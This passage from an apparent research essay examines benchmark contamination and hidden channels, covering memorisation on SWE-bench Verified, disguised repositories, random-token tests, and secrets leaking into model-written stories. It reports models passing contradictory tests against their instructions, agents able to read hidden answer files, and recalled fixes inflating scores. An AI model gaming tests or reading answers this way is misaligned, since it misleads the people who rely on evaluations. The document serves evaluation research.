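They then measured leakage by asking models about 1,744 historical events. The conversational version of talkie gave the right year and some real detail for 34.5% of the events before its cutoff and for none of the 1,025 after it. On a looser standard that ignored the year, the figures were 53.3% and 0.9%. The low rates after the cutoff suggest little leakage but don't rule out more, because a model can hold a fact without producing it. Before its conversational training, talkie met the stricter standard for only 2.9% of the earlier events, even though it had presumably already been trained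 on text about most of the ones it could later describe. TypewriterLM reached at most 6.2%, so its failure to describe later events is weak evidence that its training data excluded them.

Talkie's conversational training was another way for modern influence to enter. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged its answers during training, and Claude Opus 4.6 held practice conversations with it. After this training, the early version wrote in listicles.

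### Separating lost memory from lost ability

If a dated model does worse than a modern one on questions about the past, it may lack information the modern model memorized, or it may be less capable. On seven common tests, Kelly and colleagues' largest model averaged 58%, against 69% for Google's Gemma 3 of the same size. The version of their model used in this comparison was trained on text up to December 2024, so missing years can hardly explain the gap. They attribute such gaps mainly to scale, which includes the amount of training text as well as model size.

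*Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) presents forecasts from dated models as a conservative lower bound on accuracy. An ordinary model's score on past events is too high if hindsight helped it, so the two scores give a range for what a capable model could do without hindsight. This range is fairly narrow in Yan and colleagues' test, where the best dated model had a return effect of 0.30 points and the best ordinary model, Meta's Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, had 0.35.

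A twin narrows the range further, because the two models share a design and a training budget. Questions about events after both cutoffs help to remove whatever difference in ability is left, since neither model can remember those answers:

effect of recall = (modern score − dated score on old questions) − (modern score − dated score on new questions)

Suppose a modern model gets 80% of the old questions right and a dated one gets 60%. On questions new to both, they get 65% and 55%. The modern model leads by 20 points on the old questions and by 10 on the new ones, so ability accounts for 10 points of its lead on the old questions and recall for the other 10.

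This assumes that the difference in ability is the same for both sets of questions. That would not hold for talkie, which would have to forecast the events of 2026 without knowing about anything since 1930. The method works best with cutoffs that are close together, like those of GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 in Li and colleagues' test. DeepSeek's Brier score was better by 0.068 on the questions whose answers only it could have read and worse by 0.02 on those new to both models, so the estimated effect of recall is 0.088. But the two models come from different companies and differ in many other ways.

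DatedGPT's models for consecutive years would make a cleaner comparison. The 2018 and 2019 models have the same design and were trained on the same amount of text. A tester could have both models rate headlines from 2019, which only the later model might have memorised, and then headlines from 2020, which neither could have memorised.

Even this would withhold a whole year at a time. The counterfactual rule allows everything except the item itself, so it requires a separate model for each item. Training one DatedGPT model takes about 2,000 hours on a single A100 chip. Withholding each of Merchant and Levy's 41 mergers separately would therefore take about 82,000 hours, and the resulting models would be far smaller than the one they tested.

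## Whether success that rests on prior exposure carries over to new tasks

A company that buys a coding model wants it to fix bugs that nobody has fixed yet. If the model passed its tests partly because it had seen the answers, the company needs to know how much of that success will carry over to its own bugs. Testers can measure how far the score falls when the model gets new tasks or disguised versions of the old ones. Software repair offers the most evidence of this kind, though its best-known test also contained tasks that were nearly impossible without prior knowledge.

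### How SWE-bench Verified works

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 repair tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task began as an issue, a report of a bug or missing feature, on the code-sharing site GitHub. The project's developers resolved the issue with a patch (a set of changes to the code) and updated the project's tests to match. The model gets the text of the issue and the repository (all the project's files) as it was before the patch, then writes its own patch without seeing the tests. To pass, the model's patch must make the tests for the issue succeed without breaking anything that already worked.

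OpenAI released this version in 2024, after engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks from the original 2023 benchmark, with three engineers per task, and removed those with vague descriptions or unfair tests.

A model could also pass by looking up the developers' patch. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, which describes how the research group runs the benchmark, explains that the group blocks network access and deletes the project's later history to prevent this. These steps block two ways to find the patch, but they can't remove the same history from the model's weights.

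### Tests for details that nobody stated

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, which is 82 tasks:

| Flaw | Share of the 138 tasks |
|---|---|
| Narrow tests, which insist on one way of writing the solution | 35.5% |
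| Wide tests, which check for things the description does not mention | 18.8% |
| Other | 5.1% |

A task from the code checker Pylint has narrow tests. The task is to make diagrams show Python's type hints. The developers' patch happened to add a function called get_annotation, and the tests import that function by name, so a patch that meets every requirement in the issue but gives the function another name fails. A task from the mathematics library SymPy has wide tests. They cover all three reported faults that the original patch fixed in one function, but the task describes only one of them.

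The auditors picked tasks that were hard for o3, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the rest of the benchmark. The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of the full benchmark. If none of them were solvable from the task input, a model without prior knowledge could score at most 83.6%. The leading score at the time was 80.9%.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. This alone doesn't prove that it recalled the solutions to all 31, since a model might guess a conventional function name or fix neighbouring faults because it is thorough. OpenAI quotes the model's reasoning for only one of these tasks.

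### A parameter from a later version

That task comes from Django, a toolkit for building websites. The tests require a new parameter, edit_only, which is not explicitly requested in the issue. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled a parameter of that name, "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2", and noted that the code it was given might be older. It decided to add the parameter, expecting hidden tests to check for the new behaviour. Django did introduce edit_only in version 4.1.

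GPT-5.2 seems to have remembered how Django later changed, though not necessarily the patch or the benchmark. A good programmer might have guessed the name, since it is a natural one for a switch that lets people edit existing records but not add new ones. But GPT-5.2's reasoning suggests that it already knew the name.

On the strict view, the pass earns no credit, because the name is in neither the issue nor the old code, and nobody needs to know it to understand them.

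The date rule can't be applied until someone chooses the date. The natural choice is the day before the developers merged their patch, because the model receives Django as it stood before the change. No release notes mentioned the parameter then, so using it counts as hindsight. If the date is instead the day of the test, the release notes had been public for years and the model was free to use them.

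Under the counterfactual rule, whether the pass counts depends on what the item includes. If the item is only the patch, deleting it from the training data would probably have changed little, because release notes, documentation and other people's code also mention edit_only. The rule would then allow the model to use that name. If the item includes every text that reveals the name, the pass does not count.

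Under the fourth view, whether prior knowledge is legitimate depends on what the score is used for. Someone who wants this feature in an old copy of Django benefits from a model that supplies the official name, because the code is more likely to keep working after an upgrade. A company with private software can't benefit this way, because nobody has published the release notes for its next version. The narrow counterfactual rule serves that company badly, since it allows a kind of knowledge the model will never have about the company's own bugs. Of the three senses of cheating, only overclaiming seems to fit. The model was open about its memory, but the score would mislead anyone who took it as a measure of skill on unfamiliar code.

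### Naming the faulty file

OpenAI also had GPT-5 question three models about every task, over 15 rounds each. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all recite details of some patches. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash produced the exact new pattern for checking usernames and the line numbers of the change. OpenAI gives examples without a count, so its probes show that the models had stored some answers but not how often this helped them.

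*The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Moghaddam, 2025) tested for the effect on a narrower task. Ten OpenAI and Anthropic models were given a project's name and an issue's text, without any code or list of files, and asked which file needed changing. They named a correct file for 60–76% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks.

Some issues mention the file, so Liang and colleagues also reported results without those issues. The table averages them over the ten models.

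| Source of the issues | Correct file |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 59% |
| Other tasks from the original SWE-bench | 57% |
| Later issues from three of the same projects | 39% |
| Early issues from two other popular projects, pandas and PyTorch | 37% |

Liang and colleagues conclude that the models had memorized particular tasks. The 20-point drop from old to later issues in the same projects is good evidence for that, but it is an imprecise measure of memorization. The later issues postdate the benchmark but not necessarily the models' training cutoffs, so some models may have been trained on some of them too. Later issues may also be harder or involve newer files. The models did about as well on the other old tasks as on the Verified ones, so these results give little reason to think they had memorized the Verified tasks more than the others.

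The 39% is far above chance, since the projects in SWE-bench Verified average 764 Python files. A model that can identify the right file for a new issue without seeing the code must have learned something about how the project is organized, or how such projects are usually organized.

Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025) ran a similar test in *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?* and say it should be "logically impossible to solve". Claude 3.5 and 3.7, given only the issue, named every file that needed changing for 65% and 63% of the SWE-Bench-Verified tasks, but for only 12% of issues from five other Python projects.

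Much of that gap probably comes from the size of the fixes. When naming one correct file counted as success, the two models scored 73% and 71% on Verified, and 43% and 45% on the other projects. So fixes in the other projects must often have involved several files, which makes naming them all much harder. On 50 issues from September 2025, months after Anthropic had released both models, they still named at least one correct file in 34% and 30% of cases. Some of those issues may have mentioned the file. Even so, the test looks difficult but possible to pass without remembering the fix.

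### Disguising the project

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, kept the old bugs and disguised the code around them. Their system, SchrodingerRepo, rewords the issue, renames the project's own files and functions, reorders the definitions within files, and rewrites the code near the bug without changing what it does. For example, Django's QuerySet might become LedgerSuite, with "Query" changed to "Ledger" wherever it appears. Software translates the new names in the model's commands back into the real ones. The project's tests confirm that the reordered and rewritten code still has the bug and otherwise works.

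The table shows the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks that each model solved.

| Model | Original | Names changed only | Full disguise | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 37.2% | 36.2% | 8.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 40.4% | 35.6% | 11.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 66.8% | 6.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 56.7% | not tested | 42.3% | 14.4 |

Gemini attempted only the 300 tasks that showed the strongest signs of leakage, so its larger fall isn't comparable with the other models'. Rewording the issue made almost no difference to the other three models. Changing the names caused most of GPT-5.1's fall and all of DeepSeek's.

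But names also carry meaning. A programmer who has never used Django can guess what a QuerySet is, but the name LedgerSuite wouldn't help them. Hiding company names from a forecasting model also removes useful information.

Chen and colleagues therefore tried the disguise on 110 tasks from SWE-rebench, a benchmark that keeps adding recent issues. All 110 were newer than GPT-5.4-mini, the only model they tested on them. The model solved 17.27% of the tasks both with and without the disguise, and they conclude that the disguise does not make tasks harder.

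That conclusion is based on 19 successes. On the old tasks, the disguise reduced GPT-5.4-mini's successes by about a quarter. The same reduction from 19 would be fewer than five tasks, a difference that chance could easily hide. The number of steps the model took is better evidence. The disguise increased it by 76% on the old tasks and only 8% on the new ones.

For both models whose steps the team categorized, more than 80% of the extra steps on the old tasks went into exploring the code. In one Django task, the model took 37 steps with the real names and 217 with the disguise, yet submitted the same patch. The disguise kept it from using its prior knowledge of the project's layout, but it could still find and fix the bug.

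This makes the drops in the table hard to interpret. The disguise may have kept the model from recalling a remembered fix, or from using its familiarity with the project, which would also help with new bugs. The comparison with newer tasks doesn't separate these explanations, because those tasks came from a different benchmark. Testing new Django bugs with and without the disguise would be more informative.

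### Removing the tasks a model has probably seen

*BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) left the tasks unchanged and removed those whose fixes a model had probably read. Developers tend to train on recent copies of public projects, which contain every earlier fix that nobody has since removed. BenchChecker first looks for signs that a model trained on the project, by checking whether the model can complete snippets of the code with rare words that the context doesn't give away. It then looks for the fix in the last version of the project before the model's training cutoff. For three models with public training data, it flagged 98% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks they had seen and at most 10% of those they had not.

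For Claude 4 and GPT-5, it flagged about two-thirds of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The top ten entries on the benchmark's public ranking had success rates 5–12% lower on the remaining tasks than on the full set (a drop from 50% to 45% counts as 10%). For tasks that would take an engineer one to four hours, the rates were 20–29% lower. Wu and colleagues infer that models rely more on memory when bugs are harder.

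Only 42 tasks are of that length, and at most 25 remain after the removal. One entry using Claude 4 Sonnet solved 14 of the 42 and 6 of the remaining 25. With two more successes among those 25, its success rate would hardly have fallen.

The overall figures have a different problem, because a larger share of the remaining tasks are long. The same entry's score fell from 76.8% to 70.1%. Weighting its success rates on the remaining tasks by the original mix of lengths gives 73.9%. More than half of the apparent effect of contamination therefore comes from the harder mix.

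Older models lost much more than newer ones. GPT-4 (2023) fell from 22.4% to 12.9%, a relative drop of 42.5%. The best entry using GPT-5 dropped by 10.3%, and the smallest drop in 2025 was 5.2%. Wu and colleagues take the trend as a sign that newer models generalize better. That is plausible, though relative drops also tend to shrink as scores approach the maximum.

The remaining tasks may not be new to the models. Many remain because later developers removed or rewrote the fix, and a model may have read an older copy of the code or the discussion of the issue. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the method misses both kinds of exposure. A model that had seen many of the "unseen" tasks would show a small drop even if it relied heavily on memory.

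A model that has seen a fix can still fail. For 30 of the flagged tasks, none of the ten leading entries produced a working patch. In 16 of these, the models usually failed because they changed the wrong part of the code.

### Familiarity as useful knowledge

An engineer who has worked on Django for ten years will fix next month's Django bug faster than a newcomer, and people don't consider that cheating. A model that has read the whole project may have the same advantage. If so, high scores on SWE-bench Verified partly reflect knowledge that will remain useful, and discounting that knowledge would understate how much the model will help Django's users.

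Several findings support the view that this success carries over to new tasks. Models found the right file for many issues that were too recent for them to have read. Disguising the project mainly made them take longer to find their way around, and future tasks in the same project will still use the real names. Leading models also did nearly as well on tasks that BenchChecker did not flag as on flagged tasks of similar length, except for the longest ones. All ten leading entries solved the same 61 of these supposedly unseen tasks, although the issue suggested the solution in 21 of them.

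Familiarity with a project doesn't fully explain the models' success. They did 20 points worse at placing later issues from the same projects than old ones, and familiarity alone should have helped about equally with both. Models can also recite parts of particular patches, and that knowledge is of no use for a bug that nobody has fixed. Before disguising anything, Chen and colleagues gave each model a task's ID and a few fragments of the issue, and had experts judge what it could add. They found that every model could recall part of the patch or the tests in more than 18% of tasks.

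The evidence therefore supports treating the benchmark scores as somewhat inflated for people who work on the projects it covers, and as more inflated for everybody else. Epoch AI describes the benchmark as mainly testing simple bugs in a few well-known repositories, and questions whether its results extend to private code. A company's own software has names and a layout that the model has never seen, so scores on the disguised tasks probably predict its performance there better.

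Familiarity with a problem can also lead a model to the wrong answer. In *Recitation over Reasoning*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected 158 text puzzles, mostly at elementary-school level, and changed a few words in each so that it needed a different approach. In one, two cars start 300 km apart and drive towards each other at 60 and 70 km/h, and the question is when they meet. In the altered version they drive in opposite directions, so they never meet, but OpenAI's o1 still gave the wrong answer. Its score fell from 86% on the original puzzles to 30% on the altered ones, and DeepSeek-R1's fell from 86% to 23%.

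Yan and colleagues tested whether the models had treated the changes as typing errors and answered the question the user seemed to intend. They told the models that the puzzles contained no mistakes and to follow the wording strictly, which raised o1's score only to 41% and DeepSeek-R1's to 26%. A fifth of the text puzzles have no solution, so some failures may come from a tendency to give one anyway rather than from reciting a familiar method.

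All of those models date from April 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to how current models perform. Alzahrani and colleagues' 2026 study found similar behavior with pictures of rabbits with four ears. In software repair, BenchChecker's results suggest that newer models depend less on having seen the answer, but its tasks are ordinary bugs, not designed to make a remembered answer wrong.

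### The tests that came next

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. OpenAI's probes had found some contamination in SWE-Bench Pro too, but it was rarer, and no model could reproduce a complete patch from memory.

The recommendation lasted less than five months. Hyrax's *SWE-Bench Pro Is Broken. So Is Your Procurement Logic* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew it on 8 July, after an audit found that roughly 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken. Many of these had the old fault of testing for requirements the task did not state. In an example from The Decoder, the description called for one space but the hidden test expected two, so a model that followed the instructions would fail.

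According to OpenAI, leading models' pass rate on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks were broken, a model that solved all the sound ones and none of the others would score 70%, so a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. It may have done so from memory, or some of the faulty tests may have been too lenient, since Hyrax describes the flaws as distorting successes as well as failures.

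SWE-rebench avoids recall as long as its newest issues are more recent than the models. GPT-5.4-mini solved 17% of its March 2026 tasks, compared with 47% of SWE-bench Verified, but the two sets differ in difficulty as well as age, so the gap doesn't measure memory. Even new tasks from real projects can have tests that require details the task doesn't state.

Researchers were still using SWE-bench Verified in autumn 2026, including for SchrodingerRepo and BenchChecker, though Epoch AI now labels it "Flawed". The Decoder reports that when OpenAI gave up on SWE-Bench Pro, it recommended no replacement and called on the industry to build new benchmarks.

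## How to build tasks that no prior knowledge can solve

Newer coding benchmarks use recent bugs to prevent recall, but those bugs still come from projects that models know a good deal about. A tester who only wants to detect leaks can choose an answer that has nothing to do with the world, such as a string of random characters. Prior knowledge can't help a model guess that answer, so success means the answer leaked, as it would have before pretraining.

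### A target unrelated to the weights

The target has to meet two conditions. The task input must leave it open, so H(Y|X) must be large. Permitted knowledge must not narrow it down either:

I(Y; K | X) = H(Y|X) − H(Y|X,K) = 0

The left-hand side is the conditional mutual information, which measures how many bits of information K adds about the target beyond what the task input provides.

The tester has to consider the prompt (X) and the model's prior knowledge (K) together. Suppose a tester draws a random digit, adds the last digit of the year of the Battle of Hastings, and gives the model the last digit of the sum with an explanation of how it was calculated. The random digit has nothing to do with history, and the prompt doesn't reveal it to somebody who has forgotten the date. But a model that remembers 1066 can subtract 6, modulo 10, to recover the random digit.

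A value drawn at random after training meets the second condition, provided that the prompt contains no such clue. The weights were final before the draw and the generator did not use them, so every value is equally likely whatever the weights contain. K can therefore include everything the model has learned, and the disagreement between the four views no longer affects the result. Only the date rule needs care, because the value exists once the tester has recorded it, and K must therefore end before the draw.

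A 40-bit token can be written as ten characters, each one of 16 possibilities. That gives

16¹⁰ = 2⁴⁰ = 1,099,511,627,776

equally likely tokens, so a single guess succeeds about once in 1.1 trillion attempts. Even a million different guesses would find the token only about once in 1.1 million cases. With 16 possible roof patterns, a tester needs several successes to rule out luck. With a 40-bit token, one is enough.

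Shorter targets also work if there are several of them. Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *DyePack*, use them to catch models that trained on a published multiple-choice test. Before releasing the test, its makers add questions that contain unusual phrases. They draw a random option for each phrase and mark it as correct regardless of the question. A model that trains on the test learns to choose that option whenever the phrase appears. Other models may also have a favourite option for each phrase, but it has no connection with the draw. With B phrases and M options, the chance that such a model matches at least k of the drawn options is

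Σ C(B, i) · (1/M)^i · (1 − 1/M)^(B − i), summed from i = k to B

where C(B, i) is the number of ways to choose i phrases out of B.

Cheng and colleagues tried this on five small models with ten-option questions. With eight phrases, the models trained on the test matched seven or eight of the drawn options, while the original models matched none or one. By the formula, a model that had not seen the test would match at least seven about once in 1.4 million cases. With only one phrase, two of the five original models matched by luck. The formula holds even for a model that always answers "A", because the targets are drawn at random.

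*Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025) describes a related method that uses a secret key to watermark the wording of the questions. In one experiment, the method detected contamination with a p-value below 0.001, even though the contamination had raised the model's accuracy by only 5%.

### The procedure

A test for a hidden channel has five steps:

1. Declare K. State what the model may know, and up to what date.
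2. Draw the target. Use a cryptographic random number generator after the weights are final, draw a new value for each trial, and store it where the model cannot reach it.
3. Measure the baseline. Run the same model with the same K, but without access to the suspected channel.
4. Run the model with the channel open, and test whether it succeeds more often than the baseline and luck would explain.
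5. Remove the possible channels one at a time until success falls to the baseline.

For the roof problem, a tester could paint one of 16 dot patterns, chosen at random, onto the roof in each photograph before the first generator turns the photograph into a map. Without a hidden channel, the second generator would correctly restore five or more of ten patterns in only about one in 5,400 tests. If it restored that many, the tester could save the maps as JPEGs, as Chu and colleagues did, to see whether the information was in the fine detail.

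The odds of a match by chance are often unknown, so the baseline has to be measured. *AgentTell* (2026) tests whether a web-browsing agent gives away something it read earlier. In a "loaded" session, the agent reads a secret on one page and then does a different task on another, where the experimenters record its choices. In a "cold" session, it does only the second task. This measures how often the agent chooses the option that matches the secret because it favors that option or because the option comes first. The experimenters also use every candidate value as the secret in turn, and keep the secret out of the web addresses, which could also reveal it.

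The last step can mislead if two channels carry the same answer, because closing only one changes nothing. In that case, the tester has to close every known channel and then reopen them one at a time.

### Secrets that show through in stories

Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, gave a model a secret word, told it not to reveal the word, and asked for a short story. A second model, normally another copy of the first, then read two stories written with different secrets and chose the one written with a given word. General knowledge helps the guesser recognize a hint, but it does not include which story went with which word. If the stories contain no trace of the secrets, the guesser will be right half the time.

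The table shows how often the guesser was right. In the second condition, the writer had to avoid any theme or image connected with the word.

| Model | Told not to reveal the word | Told to avoid all associations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | 79% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 25% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 78% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 26% |
| Grok 4 | 64% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% | 21% |
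| GPT-5.4 | 42% | 9% |

No story contained its secret word, but the word still influenced the story's subject. With "violin" as the secret, one story described an old stringed instrument. Models that had to avoid all associations tended to write about something very different, such as a furious man smashing plates when the word was "patience". This also reveals the word, since a guesser that is wrong 91% of the time would be right 91% of the time if it reversed its answers. A tester should therefore look for results below the baseline as well as above it.

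These results are less certain than the statistical tests suggest. The tests treat each model's 420 judgements in a condition as independent, but they came from only 15 stories, which Holtzman and West compared in every possible pair, in both orders and with each word as the target. However, the effect also appeared with 15 randomly drawn nouns, though more weakly, at 60–70% for the four models with the highest scores in the table.

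Presenting each pair in both orders was necessary because DeepSeek chose the first story 76% of the time when the order was fixed. With both orders, a guesser that always chooses the first story scores exactly 50%.

A tester needs to know what a model does without the secret word, as one of Sonnet's habits shows. When Sonnet had to avoid all associations with its word, it set 10 or 11 of its 15 stories in a lighthouse. When the word was "lighthouse", it wrote about a hospital waiting room, so guessing "lighthouse" from the setting of these stories would have been wrong every time.

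When the models wrote short jokes instead of stories, the secret words no longer leaked. The guesser was right 46–55% of the time, partly because the models kept telling the same jokes. Opus used one joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 words. This fits the idea that the secrets had leaked through the choice of topic, since a story lets the model choose its topic freely.

Numbers can leak too. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) gave models random numbers to keep secret. In the best case, the researchers recovered four-digit numbers from Opus 4.6's replies to harmless, unrelated requests 82% of the time, compared with 0.01% for a random guess.

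### Random tokens in software tasks

Random targets can also test whether a model uses information it is allowed to have. *DreamBench-SWE* (Singh, 2026) tests whether coding agents remember earlier work. Each of its 60 tasks has three sessions. In the first two, the agent learns something about the project, such as an exact marker that certain exported files must contain. In the third, the agent must write code that passes only if it applies what the agent learned. The marker is not in that session's prompt or in the files the agent can open. For the 30 newest tasks, a language model drafted the scenarios but left the markers blank, and a cryptographic generator filled them in.

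Singh ran every task three times with GPT-5.5. The agent passed 21 of 180 attempts without memory of the earlier sessions, and 89 with a word-for-word record of what it had learned. A second run gave 21 and 82.

The agent without memory passed 21 attempts, though it should have passed none if every task had depended on a random token. Eighteen of those passes came from six tasks that check whether an agent ignores a false or irrelevant memory, which is easy for an agent with nothing to remember. The agent with the record failed all 18 attempts at these tasks in the first run. Without the six tasks, the agent passed 3 of 162 attempts (2%) with no memory and 89 of 162 (55%) with the record. The three remaining passes may have been sensible guesses, because some of the older tasks depend on an ordinary rule, such as how to order items with the same due date.

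Singh discarded an earlier set of results because an audit found that the agents could open files outside their task folder, including the hidden answers. A random token prevents a model from recalling the answer from its weights, but it can't stop the model from reading the answer file. Singh moved the agents into containers without those files and put a test file outside the containers to confirm that the agents couldn't read it. The containers still had internet access, which the agents needed to reach the model.

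A test that requires an exact random token can also miss a channel, so failing it is weak evidence that no channel exists. At first, agents using the commercial memory service Mem0 did no better than agents with no memory. In the failures Singh examined, Mem0 had retrieved the right memory but altered characters in the token. A channel that conveys only the gist would fail this test, although it might well show up in a test like Holtzman and West's.

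### Tests that contradict the instructions

*ImpossibleBench* has a baseline of zero, because a model that follows the instructions should never pass its contradictory tests. For the tasks based on SWE-bench, the experimenters checked this by running the altered tests on the project's real fix and on unchanged code. Both should fail, so they removed the tasks in which either passed (8.8% of one set and 3.4% of the other). GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks in the first set.

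Hiding the tests from the models reduced the pass rate to nearly zero, so the models had evidently relied on seeing them. It also lowered their scores on the ordinary versions of the tasks, so blocking a source of leakage can also remove legitimate help.

Unlike a correct random token, a pass here shows that the model disobeyed its instructions, not that the answer leaked, because the models were allowed to read the tests. The result also depends heavily on how strict the instructions are. On another set of problems, stricter wording cut GPT-5's pass rate from 92% to 1%.

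### When a value only looks random

If a tester asks a language model to make up the random values, they may be easy to guess. For *Vibe Password Generation*, the security company Irregular asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a password in 50 separate conversations. It got only 30 different passwords, and one of them came up 18 times. Password-strength calculators rated a typical example at about 100 bits of entropy, but guessing the most common password would have been right in 36% of the conversations.

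Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, calculated the exact probability that models give each number when asked for a random one. In all 15 comparable pairs, the instruction-tuned version chose less evenly than the base version. One small Gemma model, choosing from 1 to 30, gave 17 a probability of 1.000 when the start of its answer was already filled in. A cryptographic generator was almost perfectly even under the same analysis.

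These habits are a problem for testers because models share some of them. For numbers from 1 to 10, the favourite was 7 in 28 of the 33 set-ups that used instruction-trained models. If one model picks the target and another has to guess it, the second may succeed because it has the same favourite, and the tester would mistake this for a leak. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) reports that strong models do fairly well if they use a tool or work through the steps of a random number algorithm, but using a random number generator directly is simpler.

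A quiz question that nobody has published can still have an answer that everyone knows, so keeping questions private does not make their answers independent of K either. Ma, Du and colleagues (2024) tried to reduce the role of prior knowledge in *KOR-Bench* by writing 125 rules and testing how well models apply them. They changed the rules so that the new versions would not appear in common training data. But they based the logic rules on textbooks and adapted the ciphers and puzzles from public websites, so a model that has practised the originals may find the new versions easier. The rules also largely determine the answers, so the benchmark tests reasoning, and a high score is not a sign of a hidden channel.

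Events after the training cutoff can still be predictable from earlier information. Suppose a model has to name the winners of elections held after its cutoff, and one candidate in each was 90% likely to win based on polls from before the cutoff. A model that always chose the favourite would be right about 90% of the time without any leak, so the right baseline is the score of a model that has read the polls but has no access to the results.

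If the tester publishes the random targets, they can enter the training data of later models, and the independence condition no longer holds for those models. Cheng and colleagues' method relies on this contamination, but anyone reusing a test for another purpose has to draw new values.

### What these tasks cannot do

A random target doesn't measure general skill. Without a channel to the answer, every model scores at chance, however capable it is, so the result doesn't help a company choose between models. When the tester deliberately provides a channel, as Singh did, the score can measure how well an agent uses it. But Singh's tasks also require programming, so an agent can remember the marker and still fail.

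These tasks are also unsuitable for training. Suppose a developer rewards a model for producing a 40-bit token that it has no legitimate way to know. An honest guess would earn the reward about once in 1.1 trillion attempts, so almost every reward would go to behaviour that uses a hidden channel. Training would then make that behaviour more common. Penalizing wrong answers and letting the model decline would make declining the best honest choice, but a model that found a hidden channel would still earn more.

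CycleGAN's training had the same fault, because it penalized errors in details that an ordinary map cannot show. Jan Czechowski asked how to change such tasks, and this fault suggests two answers. The designer can stop penalizing errors in details that the input doesn't determine, or include those details openly in the input.
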